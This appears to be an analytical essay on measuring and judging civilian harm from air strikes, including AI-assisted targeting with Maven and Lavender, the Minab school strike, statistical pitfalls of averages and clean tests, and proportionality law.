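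The civilian harm analyst Larry Lewis had access to military records of air operations in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. The public summary of his study, reproduced on the geographer Derek Gregory's blog Geographical Imaginations (2013), reports that drone strikes were "an order of magnitude more likely" than strikes by crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties per engagement. However, drones and crewed aircraft caused about the same number of casualties per "incident".

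These findings are consistent because an engagement is any use of force against a target, while an incident is an engagement that causes civilian casualties, as Lewis later explained to Gregory for Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*. Drones had ten times the civilian harm rate of crewed aircraft, but a harmful strike by either hurt about the same number of people.

Drones accounted for only 5 or 6 per cent of the weapons that aircraft released. If they made the same share of engagements, and each engagement caused ten times as many civilian casualties on average as one by crewed aircraft, drones would have caused about 35 to 39 per cent of the casualties and crewed aircraft the rest. Truthdig's opening sentence can be read as saying that drones caused ten times as many casualties in total, which is incorrect.

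Lewis and Sarah Holewinski attributed the drones' higher harm rate partly to their crews' limited training in avoiding civilian harm. A comparison of units with and without AI would also reflect differences between the people in them. An army that finds a higher harm rate in its AI-equipped units might need to retrain the staff and keep the software.

The tenfold gap might also reflect different missions, but outsiders can't check this while the data are secret. Gregory points out that many crewed strikes relied on drone surveillance. In February 2010, shortly before the study period, a drone crew tracked three vehicles in Uruzgan province, and helicopters then attacked them, killing 15 to 21 civilians. A database that recorded only which aircraft fired would class this as a crewed strike. A database of AI-assisted strikes would have the same problem if it recorded the software that guided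 the weapon but not the software that suggested the target.

Lewis did not expect the same ratio to hold elsewhere. A platform's record of civilian harm can also change quickly without any change to the platform. *New study may explode some myths about drones*, a Just Security review of Lewis's later work on CIA strikes in Pakistan, argues that combining several years hid a fall in civilian casualties there to nearly zero in 2013. Reported civilian deaths from drones in Afghanistan at least tripled that year.

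### Evidence that AI reduced harm

Lewis does not oppose the technology. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) examine how militaries could use AI to protect civilians, and call their work a first step. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes Palantir engineers demonstrating software that combines several sources of data to vet targets faster and more accurately. Palantir has recently made civilian protection part of its sales pitch, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). Its spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians.

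The mechanism is plausible, but a proposal, a demonstration and a company's statement do not measure harm. Maven's developers may never have planned to measure it. An Inside Story review of Manson's book concludes that the developers mainly wanted to save soldiers' lives and seem to have given little attention to civilian casualties.

A claim that an AI system reduced civilian harm needs the same scrutiny as Shabibi's headline. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that CIA strikes in Pakistan killed more than three civilians each on average under President Bush and fewer than one under Obama. If a contractor had installed targeting software in January 2009, when Obama took office, it could have claimed credit for cutting civilian deaths per strike by two-thirds. An evaluator would need to check whether the rules, weapons or targets had changed, as in Somalia.

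Public records are also more likely to show an AI system's failures than its successes. When software leads a crew to attack the wrong car, survivors may speak to a reporter, as Barakat did, but nobody outside the military hears about a strike that a commander cancelled because the software showed a family in the house. Armed forces that believe AI saves lives could publish the number of strikes they cancelled because of it, with enough detail for an independent reviewer to check a sample.

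Such a review is becoming harder in the United States. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon has cut key civilian protection staff and scrapped a records database. Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025, according to DeCamp's *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026). The command has acknowledged 230 strikes in Somalia since the start of that year, 50% more than in Shabibi's entire "after" period.

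## Finding the strikes that an average conceals

A single drone strike that allegedly killed five people could change the result of the before-and-after comparison for Somalia. In larger campaigns, one attack can kill more civilians than hundreds of others combined. An evaluator who has only the average can't tell whether an air force often harms a few civilians or occasionally kills many, and the two problems need different remedies.

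### Two attacks in Yemen

From 15 March to 6 May 2025, the United States bombed the Houthis, an Iranian-backed group that controls much of northern Yemen. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports more than 1,000 strikes in the campaign and at least 224 civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents. The average is about 0.2 civilian deaths per strike.

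On 17 April, a series of strikes on the port of Ras Isa killed at least 84 civilians. On 28 April, a strike on a detention centre in Saada killed 68. These two attacks account for 152 deaths, or 68 per cent of the total. The other 28 incidents killed 72 people, an average of two to three each, and roughly 970 strikes have no recorded civilian deaths. Excluding the two deadliest attacks lowers the average from 0.22 civilian deaths per strike to 0.07.

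The two attacks also dominate any description of the victims. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* entry for the port lists 81 or 82 men and three or four children, and most of the dead worked at the port. An analyst who inferred the number of fighters from age and sex would count nearly all these men as fighters. The Airwars entry for the detention centre, which held mostly African migrants, lists 68 dead, at least 47 injured and about 115 detainees, so the strike may have harmed all of the detainees.

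The Yemen Data Project, another monitor, counts only 339 American strikes and at least 238 civilian deaths. Its average of 0.7 deaths per strike is more than three times as high, mainly because it counts strikes differently. If Airwars' tolls for the two attacks are right, those attacks still account for 64 per cent of the Yemen Data Project's total. The share of deaths in the worst attacks is easier to compare between sources than an average, because it doesn't depend on the number of strikes that killed no civilians.

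Concentration also makes small samples unreliable. Suppose an auditor investigates a random 100 of the 1,000 strikes. The sample has an 81 per cent chance of missing both of the two deadliest, in which case the auditor will probably estimate about 70 deaths for the whole campaign. If the sample includes the port, the estimate will be about 900. The auditor would do better to investigate every strike with a large reported toll and a random sample of the rest.

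Before-and-after comparisons have the same weakness. Both attacks came in the second half of the campaign. If the Americans had introduced a new targeting tool at the midpoint, and the other 72 deaths had split evenly, civilian deaths would have risen from 36 in the first half to 188 in the second. A critic could report a fivefold increase, although the whole difference would come from those two attacks. Investigators would need to find out what part the tool had played in each.

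### What the United States accepted

Congress has required the Pentagon to report on civilian casualties every year since 2018. In its report for 2025, made public in August 2026, the Pentagon acknowledged 80 deaths at the port, 68 at the detention centre and five in a strike in the capital, Sanaa, on 6 April. The Sanaa strike hit the home of a sheikh who may have belonged to the Houthis. He survived, but at least three of his children died. The only comparable toll the United States had acknowledged in recent years was 105 deaths in Mosul in 2017.

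The 153 deaths the military accepted in Yemen are 68 per cent of Airwars' minimum, but they come from only three of at least 30 incidents, and Airwars had referred all three to the military. The other 27 or so incidents killed about 69 civilians by Airwars' count. A military that recognises only the deadliest incidents can't use its records to notice that a routine type of strike has become more dangerous, the way American staff in Afghanistan did in 2011.

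The Pentagon also recognised one death in Somalia and one in Iraq, both from earlier incidents. It recognised no civilian harm from its declared strikes in Nigeria and Syria in 2025, and left out its attacks on boats that it said were carrying drugs.

Civilian deaths alone don't settle whether an attack was lawful. Amnesty International's *It Is a Miracle We Survived* investigates the strike on the detention centre between 4:00 and 4:30 a.m. Amnesty concluded that the strike was indiscriminate and called for a war crimes investigation, according to The Intercept (2025).

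### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Satellite images described in The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* showed at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres that included the school and neighbouring buildings. At least one of the weapons was a Tomahawk cruise missile. A UN fact-finding mission later concluded that two cruise missiles had hit the school.

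The mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 dead, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175. By any of these counts, this one attack accounts for about a tenth of the roughly 1,700 civilian deaths reported in the war, a total that may include people killed by Israel.

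#### The outdated record

*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Amnesty's analysis of satellite images, which shows that the school building was inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. The naval base was still less than 100 yards away.

The Pentagon has investigated the strike but hasn't published its findings. Most of what outsiders know comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to people involved in the review. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) relays their account that American databases still listed the building as a Revolutionary Guards facility, though images had shown separate entrances, a playground and sports markings for years. Some intelligence analysts had noticed these changes, but nobody had entered them in the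 main targeting database. One reason may be that Iran's navy was not a priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which The New York Times (2026) says had concentrated more on Iran's missiles.

Bloomberg's sources say the Maven Smart System then recommended the school, among other sites, for attack on the first day. They also say that some staff at Central Command, which ran the American campaign, trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that work on target lists that took hours in earlier wars now took minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, and Bloomberg links this partly to staff cuts.

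A person relying on the same record could have made the same mistake without any software, so saying that AI mistook a school for a base is too simple. The stronger criticism is that, with several more hours, somebody might have looked at a recent image or heard from the analysts who had noticed the playground. That is plausible, but knowing how much the speed mattered would require records of how often the slower process caught such errors.

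#### Replies from Palantir and American officials

Palantir, which supplies Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Pentagon officials say that Maven doesn't select targets independently and that human commanders decide whether to strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, also believes that a person made the final decision. All of this could be true even if the critics are right, because they say that people approved a bad recommendation too readily.

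President Trump at first blamed Iran. By June he said that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, which stops short of accepting responsibility. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck.

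The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that an intelligence review tied to the strike had been delayed. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to delay publishing the official findings until after the midterm elections. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the findings were still unpublished on 26 November, after the elections.

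#### The UN mission's finding

In September 2026, the UN mission of independent experts found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission's findings aren't legally binding. According to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a Reuters report, the mission said the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The mission found no evidence of military use of the school.

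The mission concluded that the Americans aimed at the school building and were reckless about whether it was civilian. It did not conclude that they knew it was a school and wanted to kill the children. Some coverage is easy to misread on this point, such as Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), an article for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, which opens by saying that the United States "intentionally targeted a school building".

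The mission's explanation also differs from Bloomberg's. A false report that a commander is present and an outdated label on a building are separate errors that need different remedies. Both may have contributed, since a building already listed as military would make the report about the commander easier to believe. The unpublished review could presumably show whether one or both did.

The White House and the State Department rejected the findings. A White House spokesperson said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Outside the government, Rona (2026) also criticizes the mission's reasoning in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, and thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

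The mission reached a similar conclusion about a strike on a sports hall in Lamerd on the same day. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that missiles released clouds of tungsten pellets over the hall and nearby homes, killing 22 civilians. Central Command denies attacking the city that day.

### How accuracy statistics would record the school

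Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that highly accurate guided weapons hit the school and the compound, and found no sign that the weapons had missed their targets. The UN mission agreed that the school was the intended point of impact. The strike would therefore count as a success in a measure of weapon accuracy, even though a missile that missed by 100 metres might have killed far fewer people.

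| Statistic | How the strike on the school would count |
|---|---|
| Guided-weapon share | Two more guided weapons |
| Hit rate | Two hits |
| Targets struck | One more target |
| Identification accuracy, checked against the old database | Correct |
| Identification accuracy, checked against recent images | Wrong |
| Civilian harm rate | One harmful strike, the same as a strike that injured one person |
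| Average civilian deaths for the first day's 1,000 targets | Rises by 0.16 |

Only two of these figures would show any sign of a disaster, and the signs are weak. If the other 999 targets had been correct, identification accuracy for the day would still have been 99.9 per cent. The average would also have risen by 0.16 if 157 separate strikes had killed one person each.

### The changes at Central Command

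After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more open-source information and have stricter procedures for reviewing planned targets.

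These changes address the right problem, because the school had its own website and a routine search of public information could well have revealed the error. But Maven can't correct the military's main database by itself. Unless a person updates the record, the wrong label could reappear in the next target list or in other software that uses the database.

How well such a check works depends partly on what people do with its warnings. Suppose that 10 out of 13,500 proposed targets are really schools or clinics. The software catches nine of them but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the genuine military sites, about 270. Analysts then receive 279 warnings, and only one in 31 is right. If they spend an hour on each, seven people can clear the list in a working week and prevent nine strikes on schools or clinics, which is well worth the time. If they have to clear it in an afternoon, they may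 start to dismiss the warnings out of habit. An evaluator should therefore ask whether the software has this check, how many warnings it produced and what happened to the targets it flagged.

### What a clean test can rule out

Before trusting the improved system, an army might test it on 1,000 targets whose true nature the army already knows. If the system never recommends a school or any other building full of civilians, that is reassuring but doesn't prove that its failure rate is zero.

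To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, an evaluator looks for the rate *p* at which 1,000 clean trials in a row would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

*(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 1,000 = 0.3%*

This is the 95 per cent upper limit. When there are no failures, the limit is about three divided by the number of trials, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. Even a rate of 0.3 per cent would mean about 40 failures over the 13,500 strikes reported in Iran.

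Forty is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. But the test can't distinguish a perfect system from one that would cause several disasters in a long campaign. If the true failure rate were one in 13,500, the system would pass the test 93 per cent of the time. Over 13,500 strikes, it would then have a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one disaster. Over 1,000 strikes the chance would be only 7 per cent, so an army that uses a tool to attack much more often needs stronger evidence that the tool is safe. Bringing the upper limit down to one expected failure in 13,500 strikes would take about 40,000 clean trials.

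Real strikes can also serve as trials if somebody investigates them properly. An army that has carried out 10,000 strikes without a known disaster has learned little from them if it never checked for civilian casualties.

#### Errors from a shared database

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, but errors from outdated records often aren't. If nobody has reviewed the files on Iran's naval sites for ten years, many of them may be wrong, while nearly all the files on missile sites are correct.

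Suppose the army's 1,000 test targets come from 20 sets of files, and each set is either current throughout or badly out of date. A clean result then amounts to only 20 independent trials, so the upper limit rises from 0.3 per cent of targets to 14 per cent of sets. The army would learn a great deal from testing a few targets in each of 200 other sets, but hardly anything from testing another 1,000 in the same 20.

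The test also needs correct answers from a source other than the database. If the army had checked Maven's recommendations against its own records before February 2026, it would have counted the school in Minab as a correctly identified military site.

The same problem affects layers of checking. If the software, an analyst and a lawyer each miss one outdated record in ten, and their mistakes are independent, one such record in 1,000 gets past all three. But if all three consult the same database, whatever misleads the first will mislead the others, and one in ten gets through. An official who points to three separate reviews should be able to say what information each reviewer had that the others lacked.

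One advantage of shared errors is that a single correction can fix them everywhere. After Minab, an army could search its database for every building on the edge of a base that is now separated from it by a new wall. If the army finds 30 more schools this way and removes them from its target list, that might prevent more harm than years of improvements to missile guidance.

### Measures that show concentration

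Two campaigns with the same number of strikes and the same death toll have the same average number of deaths per strike, but they can need completely different remedies. Both campaigns in this table are invented.

| | Campaign A | Campaign B |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Civilian deaths | 200 | 200 |
| Average deaths per strike | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Strikes that killed no civilians | 800 | 970 |
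| Strikes that killed one or two | 200 | 28 |
| Strikes that killed more than 50 | 0 | 2 |
| Deaths in the worst strike | 1 | 72 |
| Share of deaths in the deadliest 1% of strikes | 5% | 80% |

Campaign A's commanders should look at ordinary practice, such as bomb size and how long crews watch a house before attacking. In campaign B, halving the deaths in all 28 smaller incidents would save 28 people, while preventing one of the two disasters would save 72. B also has the lower civilian harm rate, 3 per cent against A's 20, so a spokesman who quoted only that figure could make B look much safer than A.

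The toll of the worst strike is the easiest of these measures to obtain, and is often available early because journalists and monitors investigate large incidents first. Reports should give the strike's date and place so that others can check the toll. But the toll describes only one event, and a campaign with more strikes has more chances to produce a very bad one.

The share of deaths caused by the deadliest 1 per cent of strikes is more stable. For Yemen, that is ten of 1,000 strikes. If exactly 30 incidents killed civilians, Airwars' totals imply that the ten deadliest caused between 77 and 91 per cent of the recorded deaths. The analyst has to decide whether to count a series of strikes on one port as a single event. Doing so makes more sense if one decision lay behind the whole series, because an investigator would want to examine that decision.

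This share can fall without anybody becoming safer. If the smaller incidents in Yemen had killed 300 people instead of 72, the two worst attacks would have accounted for 34 per cent of deaths, down from 68, even though the campaign would have been much deadlier. Reports should therefore give the total number of deaths alongside the share.

The full distribution avoids most of these difficulties. A short table can show how many strikes killed no civilians, one to four, five to nineteen, twenty to forty-nine, and fifty or more, with a separate row for strikes nobody has investigated. Without that row, readers will assume that every strike missing from the casualty records was harmless. Recorders also miss small incidents more often than large ones, so harm tends to look more concentrated than it was. If Airwars missed 100 deaths in small incidents in Yemen, the two worst attacks' true share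 of deaths was 47 per cent.

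## Judging proportionality from casualty figures

Casualty figures cannot settle whether an attack was proportionate, because that depends on the civilian harm commanders expected beforehand and what they hoped to gain. Even so, a government may cite a low civilian share of deaths as proof that its campaign was lawful, while its critics cite a high death toll as proof that it was not.

### Proportionality, distinction and precautions

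The proportionality rule appears in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(5)(b), which Crimes of War's *Art 51* reproduces, prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 requires planners and commanders to apply this test. The United States and Israel have not ratified the Protocol, but both accept the rule as binding customary law.

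Proportionality compares the civilian harm and the military advantage expected before an attack. The expected harm is what a reasonable commander would have foreseen from the information available. The expected advantage has to be specific, such as destroying a rocket launcher, and a vague hope of hurting the enemy's morale does not count.

There is no formula for weighing civilian deaths against military advantage. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) gave two easy examples. An army may not bomb a refugee camp just because people there are knitting socks for soldiers, but it may bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing nearby. For harder cases, the committee proposed relying on the judgement of a "reasonable military commander", but admitted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would probably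 weigh the same facts differently. In the University of Amsterdam's *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026), the legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock similarly describes "excessive" harm and "feasible precautions" as vague standards that gain meaning through interpretation.

Two other rules, which the ICRC's casebook lists alongside proportionality, apply to the same attack. Distinction limits what an attacker may aim at, so an army that deliberately bombs civilians can't defend itself by pointing to a large military advantage. The rule on precautions requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target and keep civilian harm down, for example by choosing a different weapon or time.

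An attack can be proportionate and still break the rule on precautions. Suppose that bombing an important missile store would kill a family of five next door. The harm may not be excessive, but bombing at six in the morning would still be unlawful if planners knew that the family went out at eight every morning and that the missiles would stay where they were. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* argues that attackers must exhaust such precautions before and during the proportionality assessment. Dorsey and Moffett, in their article for the Lieber Institute, complain that states instead go straight to accepting a certain level of civilian harm. The duty to take precautions continues after approval. Gillard notes in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (2018) that the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the harm will be excessive.

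### A low civilian share

Estimates of the civilian share of deaths in Gaza range from about half to more than four-fifths, but even the lowest would not prove that Israel's campaign was lawful. Some supporters of the campaign treat a low ratio of civilians to fighters killed as such proof. John Spencer, an American scholar of urban warfare, is among those who have made the weaker claim that a low ratio is evidence of Israeli restraint.

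Suppose an air force makes 990 strikes on barracks, each of which kills 20 soldiers and no civilians. It also makes ten strikes on crowded markets, each of which kills one junior soldier and 50 civilians. Civilians make up about 2.5 per cent of the dead, a very low share for a modern war. The ten market strikes were still unlawful if the attackers expected each one to kill 50 civilians for the sake of one junior soldier, and the other 990 strikes don't offset them.

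Judging proportionality by the civilian share also assumes that dead fighters are a measure of military advantage. Bombing a bridge can cut off an army's supplies without killing any soldiers. If the bomb kills one passer-by, the civilian share is 100 per cent, even though the attack may be clearly lawful.

The ratio of civilians to fighters killed might matter in one legal dispute. Sari's *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule* describes proportionality as an absolute ceiling on "incidental" civilian harm. His summary for the Lieber Institute, *Indiscriminate Attacks, Proportionality and the Meaning of “Incidental” Civilian Harm* (2025), says some scholars consider harm incidental only if it is a mere side-consequence of the attack. On that view, an attack expected to kill one fighter and 15 neighbours might be indiscriminate before anyone weighs the military advantage. But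 this would apply only to the expected ratio in a single attack, and a campaign's overall ratio would still not be a test of lawfulness.

The civilian share of deaths can at least help indicate whether bombing was random. By the Israeli army's own list, about 2 per cent of Gaza's residents were militants, so bombs dropped at random would kill about 98 civilians for every two militants. The estimate of 83 per cent suggests that the bombing wasn't random, but it doesn't show that the harm to civilians around each fighter was acceptable.

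### A high death toll

A high toll doesn't prove that an attack was unlawful. Suppose an army learns that the enemy is about to fire missiles at a city from a warehouse. Analysts watch the building for as long as they can and see three cleaners, so the commander expects three civilian deaths. But 60 displaced people, who entered through a neighbouring building, are living in the cellar, and the attack kills them all. If the army did everything feasible to check who was there, the attack was lawful.

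Another commander orders the destruction of an apartment block to kill one lookout, expecting 20 residents to die with him. The commander does not know that the residents have fled, and the attack kills only one civilian, a caretaker. The attack is unlawful because the commander expected excessive harm. Anyone who compared the two attacks by their death tolls would think the lawful one was far worse.

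The ICTY committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia faced real cases like these. Much of the material it received reported civilian deaths and implied that NATO had therefore committed crimes. On 14 April, NATO aircraft attacked vehicle convoys near Djakovica in Kosovo, killing about 70 to 75 people. Before the first bomb fell, a pilot had seen a series of burning villages, then dark green vehicles near the house that had most recently started burning. He took them for Serb forces preparing to burn the next house.

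Two days earlier, a NATO crew had bombed a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia as a passenger train was crossing it. The crew then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge and hit the train again. At least ten people died. The committee accepted that the bridge was a legitimate target and that the crew had not meant to hit the train, but its members disagreed about whether the second attack was reckless. Amnesty International's *NATO Intervention in Yugoslavia, “Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?* was more critical. Amnesty thought NATO's explanation suggested that the pilot had understood his mission as destroying the bridge regardless of the harm to civilians, which would violate the principles of distinction and proportionality.

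The committee recommended no investigation of any incident it reviewed. This is weaker than finding the incidents lawful, because the committee's job was only to advise on whether to investigate. Still, its members' disagreement over the train was about what the aircrew knew and did between the two bombs, which can't be learned from the death toll.

A mistaken belief about a target also has to be reasonable. In February 1991, two American laser-guided bombs killed at least 408 civilians in a Baghdad shelter, according to the magazine Cabinet. General Merrill McPeak, the US Air Force's chief of staff at the time, said in 2021 that satellite data had led the Americans to believe the shelter was a military command centre, and he called it a legitimate target. Whether the attack was lawful depends partly on what else the planners could have found out.

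Nasu (2025), in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, similarly argues that destroyed housing does not always indicate an indiscriminate attack, because the attacker's obligations depend on the objective, the information and resources available, and battlefield conditions. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post adds that the law permits mistakes only if they are reasonable. Both points are sound for a single attack but become weaker defences when an army keeps making the same mistake.

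### Repeated gaps between forecasts and results

Suppose planners forecast an average of three civilian deaths per strike, and investigators find an average of nine across 200 strikes. Nine deaths in a single strike could be bad luck, but an average of nine over that many strikes almost certainly means the forecasts are too low. Once staff know this, a commander who receives a forecast of six should expect about 18 deaths, and an attack that looked proportionate may no longer be.

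Investigators checking casualty forecasts have to include the strikes that harmed nobody. If each strike has a one in ten chance of killing ten civilians and otherwise kills none, a forecast of one death per strike is correct on average. An investigator who looks only at the deadly strikes will find ten deaths in each and wrongly conclude that planners underestimated the harm tenfold.

A gap matters more in law if the attacker knew about it. This makes the warning that American officers reportedly gave Israel about its method of estimating how many people were in a building potentially important. If the warning was right and the army kept using the method unchanged, it would struggle to call its expectations reasonable. (The IDF says its methods have been highly accurate.)

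In *A Changing Standard of Feasibility*, Flanagan (2022) similarly argues that the US-led coalition in west Mosul and Raqqa failed to adapt its precautions to Islamic State's use of civilians as forced human shields. Planners who knew about this tactic had reason to doubt that a building was empty, even if they saw nobody outside.

In *“Mistakes” in War*, Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan study the US military's own civilian casualty assessments. They argue that the military's repeated errors were the predictable result of a system that did too little to learn from them, and that recklessness can be enough to make such errors criminal. *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Margulies 2025) cites RAND's criticism that the military lacked the structures to monitor trends in civilian harm. An investigator should therefore ask whether a force ever compared its forecasts with the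 results.

Even a clear pattern does not show which strikes were unlawful. If correct forecasts would have led commanders to cancel 40 of the 200 strikes, finding out which 40 would require the file on each strike.

### Civilian allowances

Allowances raise a separate problem because they affect what officers do even with an accurate forecast. The American allowance was the non-combatant casualty cutoff value (NCV), which Adams (2017), a US military officer, describes as a limit on a decision-maker's authority.

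American planners used a threshold of 30 for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and RUSI notes that cutoff values were also used in Afghanistan. These values came into wider use under President Obama in the war against Islamic State, according to Defense Daily. The value was sometimes zero. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* describes a military report that found a strike at Hatra, in Iraq, had violated the threshold "NCV = 0". The Pentagon removed the values from its doctrine in 2018, and officials later discussed bringing them back or adopting a non-numerical alternative.

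An NCV of zero is stricter than the law, which permits some incidental civilian deaths, so a strike that exceeds it is not necessarily disproportionate. A high NCV can be looser than the law because it does not account for what a particular strike would achieve. The cases in this table are invented and assume an NCV of ten.

| Target | Expected civilian deaths | Who decides | Likely legal position |
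|---|---|---|---|
| A lookout at home, who walks to work alone every morning | 8 | The local commander | Unlawful, because the attacker could wait until he is alone |
| A crew about to fire missiles at a city | 14 | A more senior officer | Possibly lawful, if there is no safer way to stop them |

The limit is dangerous if officers treat it as permission. RUSI suggests that, given the number of strikes in Gaza, legal advice might have been little more than a check that the predicted deaths were within an acceptable rate. Verfassungsblog's *Gaza, Artificial Intelligence, and Kill Lists* (2024) relays a related concern that officers working with automated systems can fall into a routine. The high allowances reported for Gaza would be especially dangerous if officers treated them as permission, which the IDF denies.

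A per-strike allowance also doesn't limit the total. With an allowance of 15, officers could approve 2,000 strikes, with up to 30,000 expected civilian deaths in all, without exceeding their authority.

Approval records could help show whether officers were judging each case. Suppose they approved 998 of 1,000 proposals with forecasts within the limit. If they approved strikes on lookouts as readily as strikes on senior commanders, and forecasts of 14 as readily as forecasts of one, they were probably applying the limit mechanically, unless staff had already rejected the weaker proposals. A cluster of forecasts just below the limit is harder to interpret. Staff may have understated their estimates, or they may have chosen smaller bombs to get under the limit, which would be a good result. Earlier drafts of the files should show which they did.

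Graham (2018) argues in *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value* that the NCV is not itself a war crime, because of the state of mind that the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, requires for a conviction. His argument is persuasive if the value only determines who makes the decision, but less so if commanders know that officers are using the number instead of their judgement. Hathaway and Khan's argument about recklessness would then be relevant.

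### Woodcock and Rehak's analysis of Lavender

In June 2026, Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak published *Automating civilian harm*, a paper on Lavender and the law of war. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about the paper with the German news site netzpolitik.org, they argue that using such software leads to systematic violations.

Much of the argument concerns settings the army chooses, such as the score above which a person becomes a target, how many civilian deaths to accept and which type of bomb to use. *Bericht* (2026), a report by the German data protection association Deutsche Vereinigung für Datenschutz on a talk by Rehak, says that he considers these settings themselves a mass violation of the law of war. In his view, lowering the score threshold when targets ran short suggests that the army was trying to meet a quota. He also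 sees a contradiction in using less precise bombs against junior suspects, for whom the army accepted fewer civilian deaths.

Rehak rejects the defence that errors were regrettable exceptions, because software that looks for statistical similarity will always misclassify some people. He also thinks that arguing over whether a machine or a person decides distracts from the responsibility of politicians, military leaders and companies.

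Focusing on settings is useful because they apply to thousands of strikes and may leave records, whereas one officer's thinking is hard to reconstruct. If officers spent 20 seconds on each target, they had little chance to correct for the settings. But settings alone can't prove that every resulting attack was disproportionate. Some suspects may have been alone, and some officers may have refused to strike. Using a system with a known error rate isn't automatically unlawful either, because the law requires feasible verification, not certainty. An army that could have caught most of the errors with another ten minutes of checking would have a much weaker defence than one that had no way of finding them.

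*AI as moral red herring in warfare* (Rehak, 2026), a summary of another talk, makes the more serious claim that the actual goal of such systems is to produce civilian harm. If so, the attacks violate distinction and there is no need to weigh proportionality. The settings don't establish that goal, because an army that accepts 15 civilian deaths to kill one junior suspect might want the civilians dead, or it might want to kill the suspect and care very little about his neighbours.

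Military lawyers writing before the paper appeared take a different approach. If a preset number only limits an officer's authority, as Adams and the IDF both say, someone must still judge whether each attack is lawful. Nasu would also consider the information, resources and battlefield conditions at the time, which a list of settings doesn't include. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether officers actually judged the lawfulness of each attack.

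### One attack or the whole campaign

Some legal scholars share Ben Daniel's objection that reviewing attacks one at a time reveals almost nothing about their combined result. Georgetown Law, which runs a project on cumulative civilian harm, argues that the law covers individual attacks and the decision to use force but doesn't adequately require decision-makers to consider how harm builds up over time.

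An "attack" can include more than one strike. *Reflections on “Incidental Harm”* (2018) reports agreement that proportionality should be assessed at a level between a single strike and a whole campaign. When they ratified the Protocol, several states declared that they would consider the military advantage of an attack as a whole. If ten bombs on ten radars clear the way for one raid, planners can weigh the combined advantage against the combined harm. But Article 51 prohibits an attacker from bombarding several clearly separate targets in a city as if they were one.

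In the Kupreškić case in January 2000, ICTY judges suggested that repeated attacks in the "grey area" of legality might be unlawful because of their cumulative effect. The committee that reviewed NATO's campaign replied that lawful attacks do not become a crime just because there are many of them.

The judges and the committee could both be right, because the judges were discussing doubtful attacks and the committee lawful ones. Suppose that each of 1,000 attacks has a 20 per cent chance of having been excessive. Then about 200 were probably unlawful, even if nobody could prove that any particular one was. But if all 1,000 were certainly lawful, adding up the deaths would not reveal a violation of the proportionality rule.

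Judging the whole campaign could also help attackers. According to a passage quoted in the legal magazine JUSTICE, they generally prefer this scale because it lets them balance attacks that cause heavy civilian losses against attacks that cause few. Imagine that 90 attacks kill one civilian each, while ten kill 30 each for a trivial gain. A government might argue that winning the war justified all 390 deaths, and the ten worst attacks would not be examined individually. Critics who want a test for the whole campaign should therefore want it in addition to the test for each attack.

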